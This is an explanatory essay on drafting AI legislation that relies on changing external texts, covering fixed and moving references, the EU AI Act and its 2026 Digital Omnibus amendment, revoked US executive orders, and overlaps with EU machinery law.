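# Drafting AI rules that refer to laws, standards and capability definitions that are still changing

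## How a rule comes to depend on texts that are still changing

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) rarely contain all of the rules they impose. They take definitions from other laws, leave technical detail to standards (published specifications for making, testing or managing something), and identify the AI models they cover with descriptions or figures that fit the technology of the time. This saves drafters a great deal of work, but it also makes the rules depend on things that other people can change.

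A short invented clause contains all three borrowings:

> The developer of one of the most capable models shall test it under Standard 500 before offering it to consumers, as defined in the Consumer Act.

Suppose the Consumer Act covers only private individuals when parliament passes this clause, and two years later parliament extends the Act to small firms. A developer that sells only to small firms had no duty to test before the extension but may have one now, even though parliament has not amended the AI law.

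If the committee that writes Standard 500 finishes late, the developer's duty to follow it will begin before the standard exists. If the committee later drops half of the tests, the legal duty shrinks without a vote by legislators.

The phrase "the most capable models" comes to cover different models over time, even if nobody amends the rule. A developer whose model ranks among the best in March may have fallen well behind by December, and its duty then lapses although the model is as dangerous as before. A fixed numerical threshold has the opposite effect, because more and more ordinary models cross it as they improve.

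### The AI Act and its first amendment

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, borrows extensively in all three ways. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* describes it as essentially product safety legislation, with requirements that grow with the risk. The Act bans a few practices, including scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. It sets strict requirements for high-risk AI systems, which either belong to products already regulated by the older safety laws listed in Annex I or serve sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring. It also requires disclosure for chatbots and generators of synthetic images. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other firms can build into their own systems. Models that pose what the Act calls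 systemic risk are subject to extra duties. Providers of high-risk systems can rely on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Following these standards creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat the corresponding legal requirements as met unless someone shows otherwise. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under its original timetable, the bans applied after six months, the rules for general-purpose models after twelve, most other rules after twenty-four, and the rules for AI inside regulated products after thirty-six.

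*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is the first amendment to the EU's AI Act. It was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. It postpones the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and also amends the EU's regulations on aviation safety and machinery.

The Act uses a standard similar to "the most capable models" in the invented clause. Systemic risk depends on "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines as capabilities that equal or surpass those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The threshold therefore rises whenever a laboratory releases a more advanced model.

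### Fixed and moving references

Whether the developer in the invented clause must test for its small-firm customers depends on how the clause borrowed the definition of a consumer. A fixed reference, which lawyers call "static", points to another text as it stood on a given date, so later changes to that text have no effect. A moving reference, which lawyers call "dynamic" or "ambulatory", points to the text as amended from time to time. The developer must therefore start testing for these customers only if the reference is moving.

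The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide*, the drafting manual of the EU institutions, treats references from one EU law to another as moving, meaning that they follow later amendments, unless the text provides otherwise. Where an EU law refers to any other kind of law, the drafter should state whether the reference is moving or fixed. Under the guide, if a new act replaces the one referred to, the reference then points to the new act. If the legislator repeals the act without replacing it, readers have to fill the gap by interpretation. A drafter can fix a reference to a technical standard by giving the standard's year as well as its number.

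Both kinds of reference carry risks. A fixed reference lets everyone know on the day of adoption what the rule demands, but once the target changes, the two texts diverge until somebody notices and amends the rule. A moving reference keeps the texts aligned, but the content of the referring provision is then, in the words of the Joint Practical Guide, "not predetermined", because others will keep supplying the meaning of the words the legislature votes for.

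### Why legislators refer, and why AI strains the method

The most obvious reason to refer to another text is to keep the rule short. The manual gives the example of an EU rule that requires cigarette packets to show the yields of tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide. The rule names three International Organization for Standardization (ISO) methods for measuring these yields instead of copying out pages of laboratory procedure. According to the manual, a reference is worth making only if it shortens the text without making it harder to understand and if the public can get hold of the text it refers to.

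Consistency is an equally important reason to refer to an existing text. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) ties the AI Act's relief for small and medium-sized enterprises to the definition the EU has had since 2003, in a Commission recommendation. A different headcount limit in the AI Act would mean that some firms counted as small under one law and large under another.

Lawmakers also refer to standards because parliaments employ few people who can specify how to measure the robustness of a neural network, while standards committees have many. The Commission has described the AI Act as a law that sets the results to reach and leaves the technical solutions to standards and codes of practice. Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, quotes that description and objects to part of it, because the requirements are ethical and social as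 well as technical, and private standards bodies settle them with little public oversight.

This works tolerably when what a law refers to changes little while the law is being passed, as with a method for measuring tar. What the AI Act refers to changed long before the Act was finished. The Commission published its draft in April 2021. According to European Sources Online, Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, an informal agreement followed on 9 December 2023, and the Act was signed on 13 June 2024. Its general date of application was 2 August 2026, more than five years after the draft.

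Related laws changed in the meantime. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which repeals a 2006 directive, is dated 14 June 2023, the day Parliament voted on the AI Act. The AI Act, signed a year later, still listed the old directive among its product laws, and legislators updated the entry only in the Digital Omnibus. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, followed four months after the AI Act was signed. Under its Article 12, certain high-risk AI systems count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Digital Omnibus now adds this rule to the AI Act as well, to make the link between the two laws easier to see.

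The standards were also late. One reason given for the amendment in its recitals (the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law) is that delays in preparing standards had helped make compliance more burdensome than expected.

The models changed most of all. The 2021 draft assumed that each AI system has one intended purpose and classified systems by that purpose. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Schrepel (2026) points out in *Adaptive Regulation* that a single model could now give a medical diagnosis, which the draft rated high-risk; write a story, which it did not; and produce software code, whose risk depended on its use. Such a model did not fit into any single class in the draft, so the legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations.

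### Changes by the Commission

Passing a new law whenever a target is revised is slow, so EU laws often let the Commission make limited changes itself. It does this through delegated acts, binding acts that supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law. It can also adopt implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for applying a law without changing its text.

The amended AI Act provides for both delegated and implementing acts. The Commission may use delegated acts to revise the list of codes that describes which types of AI system a certification body is competent to assess. It sets the detailed arrangements for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised environments in which firms try out AI systems, through implementing acts. Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund (2024), in *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act*, say these instruments and harmonised standards are among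 the features that make the Act flexible, potentially at the expense of predictability.

A national law or a contract that applies to "the uses in Annex III" of the AI Act depends on a list that the Commission can update, and the author of that law or contract may never hear of an update.

### Five ways for references to fail

The things that go wrong fall into a few recurrent types, and one case can belong to several of them.

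- A *gap* is a case that no rule covers, often because each of two texts leaves it to the other.
- An *overlap* is a case that two rules cover at once, so that a firm does the same work twice or answers to two authorities.
- A *contradiction* arises where two rules give different answers to the same question.
- A *dangling reference* points to a target that someone has repealed, withdrawn or renumbered, or that nobody ever adopted.
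- An *outdated definition* is a definition or figure that still binds although the facts behind it have changed (the literature calls it "ossified").

Machinery provides examples of three. An AI system that keeps a machine from injuring its operator could fall under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, and recital 42 of the Digital Omnibus gives this overlap as a reason for change. The legislators moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, whose products are regulated mainly under the law of their own sector. That move alone would have left a gap, because the machinery rules did not yet contain the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission must therefore add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, to apply by 2 August 2028. The entry for the 2006 directive was also on its way to becoming a dangling reference, though the EU's default rule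 would have carried the reference over to the new regulation.

The amendment also corrects a mismatch, though not a true contradiction, within the AI Act. Article 43(3), on how providers of certain high-risk systems have them assessed, did not match the list of providers' duties in Article 16. The 2021 draft's classes assumed that every system has one purpose, so their definition would have been outdated from the first day if the Act had passed in that form.

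### The debate over future-proof law

Careful drafting at the start may prevent some of these failures. A "future-proof" law continues to fit its subject as technology changes, with little or no amendment. The EU designed its telecommunications framework to adjust to changes in the industry, and Ibáñez Colomo (2022) concludes in *Future-proof regulation against the test of time* that it largely did. For AI, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recommends defining a system by what it does rather than how it works, setting only the outer boundary in the statute, and leaving detailed classes to secondary instruments that officials can update. Ojanen concludes, with qualifications, that drafting made the AI Act more durable, and credits both its broad definition of an AI system and its specific rules for general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy had initially opposed those rules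 on the ground that the Act should regulate uses, not technology.

Schrepel draws the opposite lesson from the same episode. Broad wording can cover new cases within a framework, but it does not help once the framework's basic assumption fails, and the AI Act was rescued only because ChatGPT arrived before the Act was adopted. An earlier essay, *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025), scores eight EU digital laws against fourteen criteria of adaptability. All eight contain some mechanism for revision, but six make revision optional with phrases such as "where appropriate", and in all eight only the Commission can start it. Schrepel argues that legislators should stop aiming for permanence and build in orderly change, but concedes that rules officials can alter at will threaten legal certainty.

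The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, since Ojanen also counts the Act's provisions for later amendment in its favour. They disagree about whether the existing provisions are enough, and the Digital Omnibus is evidence for both positions. The Act requires regular review of its list of banned practices, and in 2026 the legislators added a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The change needed a full legislative procedure, which Schrepel expects to take years; this one began in 2025 and ended in July 2026. But the Act's first amendment took effect six days before the Act's general date of application, so the Act can hardly be said to have needed no revision.

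*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) rejects the shared premise that new technology calls for new statutes. Dickinson argues that laws written for one technology become brittle, and that judges can better adapt the old general rules on fraud, contract and liability for harm. The argument has some merit. Larsson and colleagues note that Sweden still regulates agreements under a Contracts Act of 1915. But courts mostly apply such general law after harm has occurred. A legislature that wants developers to run particular tests before release has to identify the models and the tests, and unless it writes out every detail itself, it will refer to other texts.

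## Listing what a draft points to and choosing fixed or moving references

A drafter has to list the texts a draft depends on before deciding how to refer to them. Each entry records the text referred to, who can change it, when it is next likely to change, and what happens to the duty if the text disappears. The European Union's drafting guide already advises drafters to consider the effect of later amendments to another text before inserting a reference to it.

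The table applies the method to six references in the AI Act, four of which the Digital Omnibus introduced. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows these four in a copy of the Act with the changes marked.

| AI Act provision | Target | Who can change the target | Next change | If the target goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art. 3(14a): who counts as a small firm | Recommendation 2003/361/EC | The Commission alone | No date set | Relief for small firms has no size limit |
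| Art. 5(1)(bb): ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material | Definitions in Directive 2011/93/EU | Parliament and Council | Commission proposed a replacement in 2024 | The ban no longer says what material it covers |
| Art. 27(4): reuse of a data protection assessment | Art. 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Parliament and Council | Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 | Firms must do the AI Act assessment from scratch |
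| Art. 42(3): cybersecurity shortcut | Art. 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act | Parliament and Council | Main duties of that act start on 11 December 2027 | Firms must prove cybersecurity separately under the AI Act |
| Annex I, Section A, point 2: toys | Directive 2009/48/EC | Parliament and Council | A 2025 regulation replaces it from August 2030 | AI in toys is no longer high-risk by this route |
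| Annex I, Section B, point 21: machinery | Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Parliament and Council; the Commission for some annexes | Commission must add AI requirements by August 2028 | No law carries the AI requirements into machinery |

The last column needs the most care, because losing a target does not always relax a law. Without the toy directive or the definitions of child sexual abuse material, the AI Act would cover less. Without the data protection and cybersecurity provisions, it would burden firms more, because they could no longer satisfy two laws with one piece of work. Without the recommendation on small firms, courts would have to decide who counts as small.

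Comparing the dates reveals mismatches. The duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III start on 2 December 2027, nine days before the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act, so the cybersecurity shortcut will have little to apply to in between. That gap hardly matters, but the problem with the toy entry is more important. The EU adopted a regulation to replace the toy directive in November 2025, yet when legislators corrected the machinery entry in the same annex the following July, they left the toy entry unchanged.

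Some texts that a draft refers to depend on other texts. Under the AI Act's original text, an AI safety component counted as high-risk if the machine it belonged to needed an outside assessment, and machinery law determined which machines those were. The Machinery Regulation lets the Commission change the list of those machines by delegated act, so a decision about machines could have changed the reach of the AI Act. The EU guide advises drafters to avoid such chains. Where a draft cannot avoid one, its list of references has to include every text in the chain.

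Other references have no citation. The amended Act requires "state-of-the-art" security for sensitive data that firms use to correct bias, so the duty changes as security practice improves. Phrases like this belong on the list too, with the industry listed as the body that can change the target.

### Choosing for each entry

Fixed references need regular checking, and moving ones let another body change the duty. Which drawback matters more depends mostly on why the drafter borrowed the text. If the aim is to keep two regimes equal, as with the definition of a small firm, the reference should be a moving one. If the other text merely had convenient wording, a fixed reference is safer, because its owners will amend it for reasons unrelated to AI. Copying the words into the new law gives the same protection and saves the reader from looking them up. The EU guide recommends copying when the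 legislator wants to keep control over a non-binding text.

Who can change the referenced text also matters. Parliament and the Council enact both the AI Act and the directive on child sexual abuse, so no definition in that ban can change without their vote, but they have no vote on the recommendation about small firms.

A drafter can make the choice explicit in a few words, such as "as amended from time to time" for a moving reference or "as in force on 1 January 2026" for a fixed one. A drafter can also use both kinds in one text. One set of British regulations makes all its references to EU instruments moving except the one to the 2004 directive on environmental liability.

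### What courts assume when the text is silent

Many drafters don't say whether a reference is fixed or moving, and the result then depends on the legal system. Under section 20 of the UK's *Interpretation Act 1978*, a reference to another enactment means that enactment as amended, unless the contrary intention appears. References in EU law to other EU laws are also moving by default. The *Legislation (Wales) Act 2019*, as enacted, made references to domestic laws moving but fixed references to EU instruments as they stood on the day the Welsh law passed.

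American courts apply a different default, called the reference canon. A general reference to a subject moves with the law on that subject, while a reference to a statute by its title or section number is fixed to the text in force when the referring law was enacted. The words "as defined in section 5 of the Consumer Act" would therefore normally include later amendments to section 5 in the UK but not in the US.

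The leading American case concerned a 1945 law in which Congress gave international organisations the "same immunity from suit" as foreign governments. At the time, that immunity was almost complete. In 1952 the State Department stopped supporting immunity for governments' commercial dealings, and in 1976 Congress wrote the narrower rule into a statute. In 2015 farmers and fishermen in the Indian state of Gujarat sued the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's lender to companies. It had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant that, they said, had polluted their land and water. Whether they could sue depended on whether the 1945 reference was fixed or moving. That question was unresolved until 2019, when the Supreme Court decided that the reference was moving. The vote was seven to one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Canon Aimed at International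 Organization Immunity* (2018).

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned in his opinion (available on FindLaw) that the words "same as" continuously link the two immunities. He found support in the canon, since the immunity of foreign governments is a body of law and not a particular section of a statute. He pointed out that Congress could have fixed the reference by granting "absolute immunity" or by naming a date, as it did in an energy statute that refers to the law before 24 October 1992.

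Justice Stephen Breyer (2019), dissenting in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, called the canon "at most a rule of thumb" and argued that purpose should decide. In 1945 Congress wanted to honour its promises to new bodies such as the United Nations, many of which buy goods and make loans as their main work. Breyer read the phrase about foreign governments as shorthand for the immunity those governments had that year. On the majority's reading, the State Department took back much of the new bodies' immunity in 1952 by changing its policy towards governments. Breyer also listed recent cases in which the Court had fixed the meaning of some terms and let others change. "Money" in a 1937 statute keeps its 1937 meaning, while the meaning of "restraint of trade" in the main antitrust law develops over time.

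Roberts makes the stronger argument about the wording. For a drafter, though, Breyer's list of cases is the more useful part of the decision, because it shows that nobody can safely predict how an American court will read a reference that doesn't specify whether it is fixed or moving.

### Whether a legislature may let its law move

Some lawyers object that a legislature has no right to make a moving reference. They argue that voters elect the legislature to make the law, and that if a duty changes whenever another body rewrites its text, that body is making law for people who never elected it. In the United States, this argument is a form of the non-delegation doctrine, under which Congress may not hand its legislative power to others.

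In *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958), the Supreme Court rejected the argument as applied to references to state law. A 1948 federal statute punished conduct on military bases and other federal land if the surrounding state punished it under its law at the time of the conduct. Prosecutors charged Sharpnack under a Texas provision enacted in 1950, after Congress had passed the statute. The majority held that Congress was continuously adopting the states' laws as its own and could exclude any it disliked. Two dissenters objected that Congress had let the states define federal crimes.

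State constitutions can be stricter. New York's, on its face, forbids the legislature to apply an existing law just by referring to it, and requires the law's text to appear in the new act. The state later had to amend its constitution so that its income tax could follow federal definitions as they change.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepts moving references (*dynamische Verweisungen*) within limits. It worries that a legislature may give up responsibility for the content of its own laws, and that citizens may be unable to find out what the law requires. The limits are stricter the more a rule restricts individual rights, and strictest in criminal law, where the constitution requires the legislature itself to define the offence. In 2016 the court struck down a penalty for breaching EU rules on beef labels because the statute left a ministry to specify which breaches were crimes.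 In 2020 it upheld a similar technique in food law because the statute itself described the forbidden conduct closely enough.

Defenders of moving references answer that the legislature chose the referenced text, knows roughly what it governs, and can end the reference by amending one line. They can add that a fixed reference is also democratically weak because it may bind people to an old text that no sitting legislator has examined. These replies are strong where the same legislature controls both texts, but much weaker where the penalty is severe and whoever wrote the referenced text is not accountable to voters, as with private standards.

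Drafters can answer much of the objection by writing the core of the duty into the law and leaving only detail to the text it refers to. The EU guide gives the same advice for readability, so that a reader can grasp the key element of a reference without opening the other text.

### When a new law replaces the target

A conversion clause is a sentence in a new law that redirects references to the law it replaces. For example, Article 94 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, repealed the 1995 Data Protection Directive from 25 May 2018 and turned every reference to the directive into a reference to the GDPR. It also turned references to the old advisory group of national regulators into references to the new European Data Protection Board.

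That clause changed duties in laws that had not been amended. The EU's rule on cookies is in a 2002 directive on electronic privacy, which defines consent by reference to the 1995 directive. From May 2018, consent to cookies therefore had to meet the GDPR's definition, which requires a clear affirmative act. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice read the cookie rule together with the GDPR in *Planet49*, a case about a lottery website that had ticked the consent box in advance.

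EU machinery law shows how a conversion clause can keep a reference valid but change what it means. The European Union's *List of Union harmonisation legislation*, Annex I of the AI Act as adopted, begins with the 2006 machinery directive, which was already due to be repealed. Article 51 of the Machinery Regulation (European Union, 2026) repeals the directive from 20 January 2027 and redirects references to the regulation, with a table that matches old provisions to new ones. The AI Act's high-risk duties for machines were originally due to start on 2 August 2027, about six months after the repeal, so the annex's reference to the directive would by then have meant the regulation.

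The conversion clause would have redirected the entry to the new regulation, which requires an outside assessment for safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour. The 2006 directive has no such category, so the redirected reference could have made some AI systems high-risk that the directive would have left out. A drafter who relies on a conversion clause should read the new target as carefully as the old one.

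In the UK, section 17 of the *Interpretation Act 1978* redirects references from a repealed provision to the one that re-enacts it, unless a contrary intention appears. Individual Acts therefore do not need to do this themselves.

Conversion clauses also work within a single law, where drafters are often careless with them. The European Union's Digital Omnibus lets the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, run its own regulatory sandbox. For that purpose, references in the chapter to national authorities mean the AI Office "where relevant", so each reader has to decide which references change.

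A drafter can avoid some dangling references by keeping existing numbers. EU practice is not to renumber articles or close gaps, and the omnibus followed it. After the legislators deleted machinery from point 1 of Section A, toys stayed at point 2. Moving a rule is riskier. The omnibus moved the permission to use sensitive data for correcting bias from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a and widened it, so a contract or national guideline that still cites Article 10(5) now points to an empty paragraph.

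### Borrowed definitions

A definition can have more legal force in the law that borrows it than in the text it comes from. The amended AI Act takes its definition of a "small mid-cap", the size category above medium-sized firms, from a 2025 Commission recommendation. A small mid-cap has fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or assets of at most €129 million.

For most breaches of the Act, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small mid-cap, it is whichever is lower. A firm with a turnover of €140 million therefore faces a maximum fine of €4.2 million if it meets the definition of a small mid-cap, and €15 million if it has too many staff to qualify. The Commission may be able to change that definition by rewriting a recommendation, which is not legally binding and needs no vote in Parliament.

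It is unclear whether the line would really shift. "Recommendation (EU) 2025/1099" is an EU act, which suggests a moving reference, but it is also non-binding and cited by number and year, which suggests a fixed one. Under the EU guide's general advice, a legislator who wants the content of a non-binding text to bind should put the words in the law itself as far as possible, which would have avoided the problem.

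Later US laws and orders cite the definition of AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, now at section 9401 of title 15 of the US Code, instead of writing their own. The definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 cites that section, as does President Trump's January 2025 order setting a new AI policy.

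Congress had copied this wording, almost exactly, from a 2019 recommendation of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In November 2023, the OECD revised its definition to allow implicit objectives and added "content" to the list of outputs, which suits systems that generate text or images. The AI Act follows the newer version. The American statute still has the older one, because copying a text has the same effect as a fixed reference to it.

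Updating section 9401 would also create a problem under the reference canon, by which a statute that cites the section by number adopts the wording in force when that statute was enacted. Laws passed before and after the update would then define AI differently while citing the same section. A court that looked to purpose, as Breyer urged, might avoid this, since the obvious reason to cite a shared definition is uniformity. Congress can remove the doubt by adding "as amended" to the citation.

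### What depended on Executive Order 14110

AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, includes Executive Order 14110 as *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). The order took its definition of AI from the statute but defined "dual-use foundation model" itself, roughly as a large general model that performs well at tasks that threaten security, the economy, or public health or safety.

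President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. He did not replace it that day, and no conversion clause identified a new source for its definitions. The definition of "artificial intelligence" survived because Congress had enacted it, but "dual-use foundation model" was defined only in the order.

Three days later Trump issued a second order (Federal Register, 2025) that instructed his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed. Work based on the old order therefore did not lapse automatically, but all of it was now in doubt. National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025) described the full effect as still under assessment.

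Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025), a law firm's account, lists two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, a national security memorandum, and a risk profile for generative AI among the Biden administration's follow-up work. What happened to each document depended on what else supported it.

The two memoranda came from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies operate. The law firm Wiley, in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, told clients to watch whether the office would revoke or update its guidance. The memoranda also had a basis in statute, because Congress had separately required guidance on agencies' use of AI, and the first memorandum took its definition of AI from a 2018 defence statute. They stayed in force for about ten weeks after the order was revoked, until the office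 replaced them in April 2025.

The Commerce Department's work had less legal support. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed requiring developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters to report to the government. Executive Order 14110 supplied both the instruction to collect these reports and the class of models covered. Trump revoked the order before the Bureau finished the rule. The Defense Production Act, the older statute that provided the reporting power, remained in force, but the Bureau no longer had an instruction to use it in this way.

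The clearest dangling reference was in the national security memorandum of October 2024, which adopted all the definitions in section 3 of Executive Order 14110. Trump revoked the order but not the memorandum, so officials applying the memorandum had to look up its terms in an order that no longer had any force. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had a similar problem with its draft guidance on misuse, which used the order's term "dual-use foundation models" in its title.

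Even finding the old wording became harder. The editors of the US Code used to print the order in the notes to section 9401. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an online copy of the code, now describes the order in a bracketed remark as "formerly set out above".

One sentence in the revoking order could have prevented most of this, for example by letting existing documents keep the old definitions until their authors replaced them. Agencies could also have copied the definition into each document. That would have kept the memorandum readable, but it would not have been enough for the reporting rule, because the instruction behind it was gone too.

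The White House has since created another category. Under an order of June 2026, described in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency and other bodies had 60 days to set up a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities. These bodies also decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The old documents cannot simply adopt this term, because "dual-use foundation model" also covered models that help people make biological or chemical weapons, or that escape human control by deception. If a new law borrowed the 2026 term, developers outside the classified process could not look up the benchmarks that determine whether the law applies to their models.

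## Writing an AI law while related laws are being negotiated

Drafters sometimes need to refer to a law that is still a bill. It has no official number, its definitions may change during negotiation, and it may never pass. The AI Act's negotiators faced this problem with several EU laws at once.

| Law | Subject | Proposed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ePrivacy Regulation | Confidentiality of electronic communications | January 2017 | Withdrawal announced February 2025 |
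| Digital Services Act | Online platforms | December 2020 | Signed October 2022 |
| Machinery Regulation | Safety of machines | April 2021 | Signed June 2023 |
| AI Act | Artificial intelligence | April 2021 | Signed June 2024 |
| Data Act | Access to data from connected products | February 2022 | Signed December 2023 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security of digital products | September 2022 | Signed October 2024 |
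| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for defective products | September 2022 | Signed October 2024 |
| AI Liability Directive | Lawsuits over harm from AI | September 2022 | Withdrawal announced February 2025 |

Parliament and the Council amend each proposal separately, usually through different committees and working groups, and no rule requires them to finish related bills at the same time. Of the seven other laws in the table, three passed before the AI Act, two passed after it and two never passed.

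### One warehouse truck under two laws

One example is a driverless warehouse truck with a camera system that recognises people and stops the truck before it hits them. The maker trained the system on images and then froze it, so it does not keep learning after the sale.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act and a new machinery law as a pair on 21 April 2021. Under its *Proposal for a Regulation on machinery products* (2021), the AI law would cover the dangers specific to the camera system, and machinery law would cover only fitting the system safely into the truck. A single assessment under machinery law would check both sets of requirements. An outside body would have to carry it out, because the market for AI safety software was still too small to provide much experience or data.

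The machinery proposal also took its definition of an AI system from the AI law. That law had not passed yet, so the reference reads "Regulation (EU) .../...", and a footnote tells the staff of the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, to insert the number later. EU drafters routinely do this for bills negotiated at the same time, but the staff can insert the number only if the other bill has passed before the first is published.

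Parliament and the Council signed the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a year before the AI Act, while they were still negotiating what counted as AI. The regulation does not define an AI system, and it omits an article from an earlier draft that divided the work between the two laws. Legislators described the technology in their own words instead. The European Parliament's summary of the adopted text, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists "safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" among the products that always need an outside assessment.

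It is unclear whether a frozen camera system is "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, thinks the phrase covers behaviour learned during training as well as continuous learning, which would include the truck. But the regulation's general principles on risk assessment, as quoted by the product-compliance software firm IBF Solutions, refer to hazards that arise during a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour. That wording fits a continuously changing system much better than a frozen one.

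The AI Act's definition avoids the problem because it covers systems whether or not they adapt after deployment. But the Act's high-risk class depends on which products need an outside assessment under their own law, so the meaning of "self-evolving" also determines how the Act treats the truck. On Intertek's reading, the high-risk rules apply in addition to machinery law. On the narrower reading, the camera doesn't trigger an outside assessment of the truck, so the high-risk rules don't apply to the camera.

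If both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation apply, the maker has to do some of the same work twice. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe, describes a risk of separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. The AI Act kept the Commission's idea of including the Act's checks in the machinery procedure, which should have prevented much of this duplication, but the requirements still overlapped. Both laws require a risk assessment, technical documentation and protection against tampering, each in its own terms.

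The European Union's Digital Omnibus ended this double coverage by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply to products in Section B, mainly the one that classifies a system as high-risk, so the truck's maker will have to follow machinery law for almost everything. Governments had disagreed about how to change the Act's relationship with sectoral laws. Germany and Italy backed Parliament's proposal, while many others raised legal concerns, according to MLex's *EU countries maintain diverging views on AI Act interplay with sectoral laws*.

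The delegated acts that must apply by 2 August 2028 have to bring the AI Act's requirements for the system itself into machinery law, such as good training data, logging and human oversight. They must also include the Act's rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Under the omnibus, these requirements need only be "reflected" and protection need only be "consistent" with the AI Act. According to EUROGIP, the real effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

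The list omits some duties. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before subjecting them to a high-risk AI system. That article does not apply to Section B products, and the Commission has no instruction to copy it into machinery law. Warehouse workers will have to rely on other laws, such as national labour law, for this information.

The omnibus also has no fallback if the Commission misses the August 2028 deadline for the delegated act. The AI Act's requirements would not come back into force for machinery in the meantime, so the truck would be subject only to the Machinery Regulation's general safety rules, which apply from 20 January 2027.

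Makers also needed standards to follow until machinery law has its own for AI. In the meantime, a system that complies with the AI Act's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the machinery requirements for high-risk AI. The truck's maker may therefore use standards written for a law that mostly no longer covers the truck. This is a sensible interim arrangement, but it depends on those standards being ready.

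### What four comparisons found

Several researchers and one politician looked for such conflicts across EU law. Bogucki, Engler and colleagues (2022) published the earliest broad study, *The AI Act and Emerging EU Digital Acquis*, while negotiators could still act on it. They compared the Commission's proposal and the amendments then circulating with fourteen other laws and bills. They also interviewed AI experts from industry, universities and civil society, and held an online workshop in June 2022. They wrote the study for CEPS, a Brussels think tank, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

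A study of the draft AI Act found 35 overlaps, gaps and inconsistencies with other laws. Fourteen concerned the GDPR and its counterpart for the police. For example, the draft treated emotion recognition as a limited risk, although data protection law often treated it as a high one. The draft also made the provider of a system responsible for assessing its risks, while the GDPR gave that job to the organisation using the system to process personal data. Four of the 35 issues concerned machinery. According to the study, it was unclear whether the AI Act or machinery law would take precedence if they set different safety requirements for the same product.

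The final AI Act dealt with some of this. It classified most emotion recognition as high-risk and banned it in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It also required certain users of high-risk systems to carry out their own fundamental rights assessments. Other people had asked for similar changes, so it is hard to say how much the study contributed. The warning about machinery came nine months before the Machinery Regulation passed, but the mismatch remained.

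In *Better regulation*, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, lists possible conflicts compiled from feedback by researchers, legal experts and the AI community. He describes them as potential overlaps that he had not proven, and he asked Parliament's legal service and the responsible committees to check them. Eleven concern the GDPR. One contrasts its principle of collecting as little personal data as possible with the AI Act's demand for complete data sets. Another asks whether a single act could lead to fines under both laws. Voss also noticed that the definitions in the machinery bill were moving away from the AI Act's as negotiations continued.

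After the Act had passed, the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung commissioned Philipp Hacker, a law professor, to study how well it fits with other laws. In *The AI Act between Digital and Sectoral Regulations*, Hacker (2024) examined the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the rules for finance, health care and cars. His main conclusion, quoted in heise online's *AI regulation*, is that the Act is "insufficiently coordinated" with the laws it complements. A large platform that builds in generative AI may have to analyse its risks under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. In health care, contradictory requirements could delay tools for diagnosing cancer, because the bodies that approve medical devices already have too little capacity.

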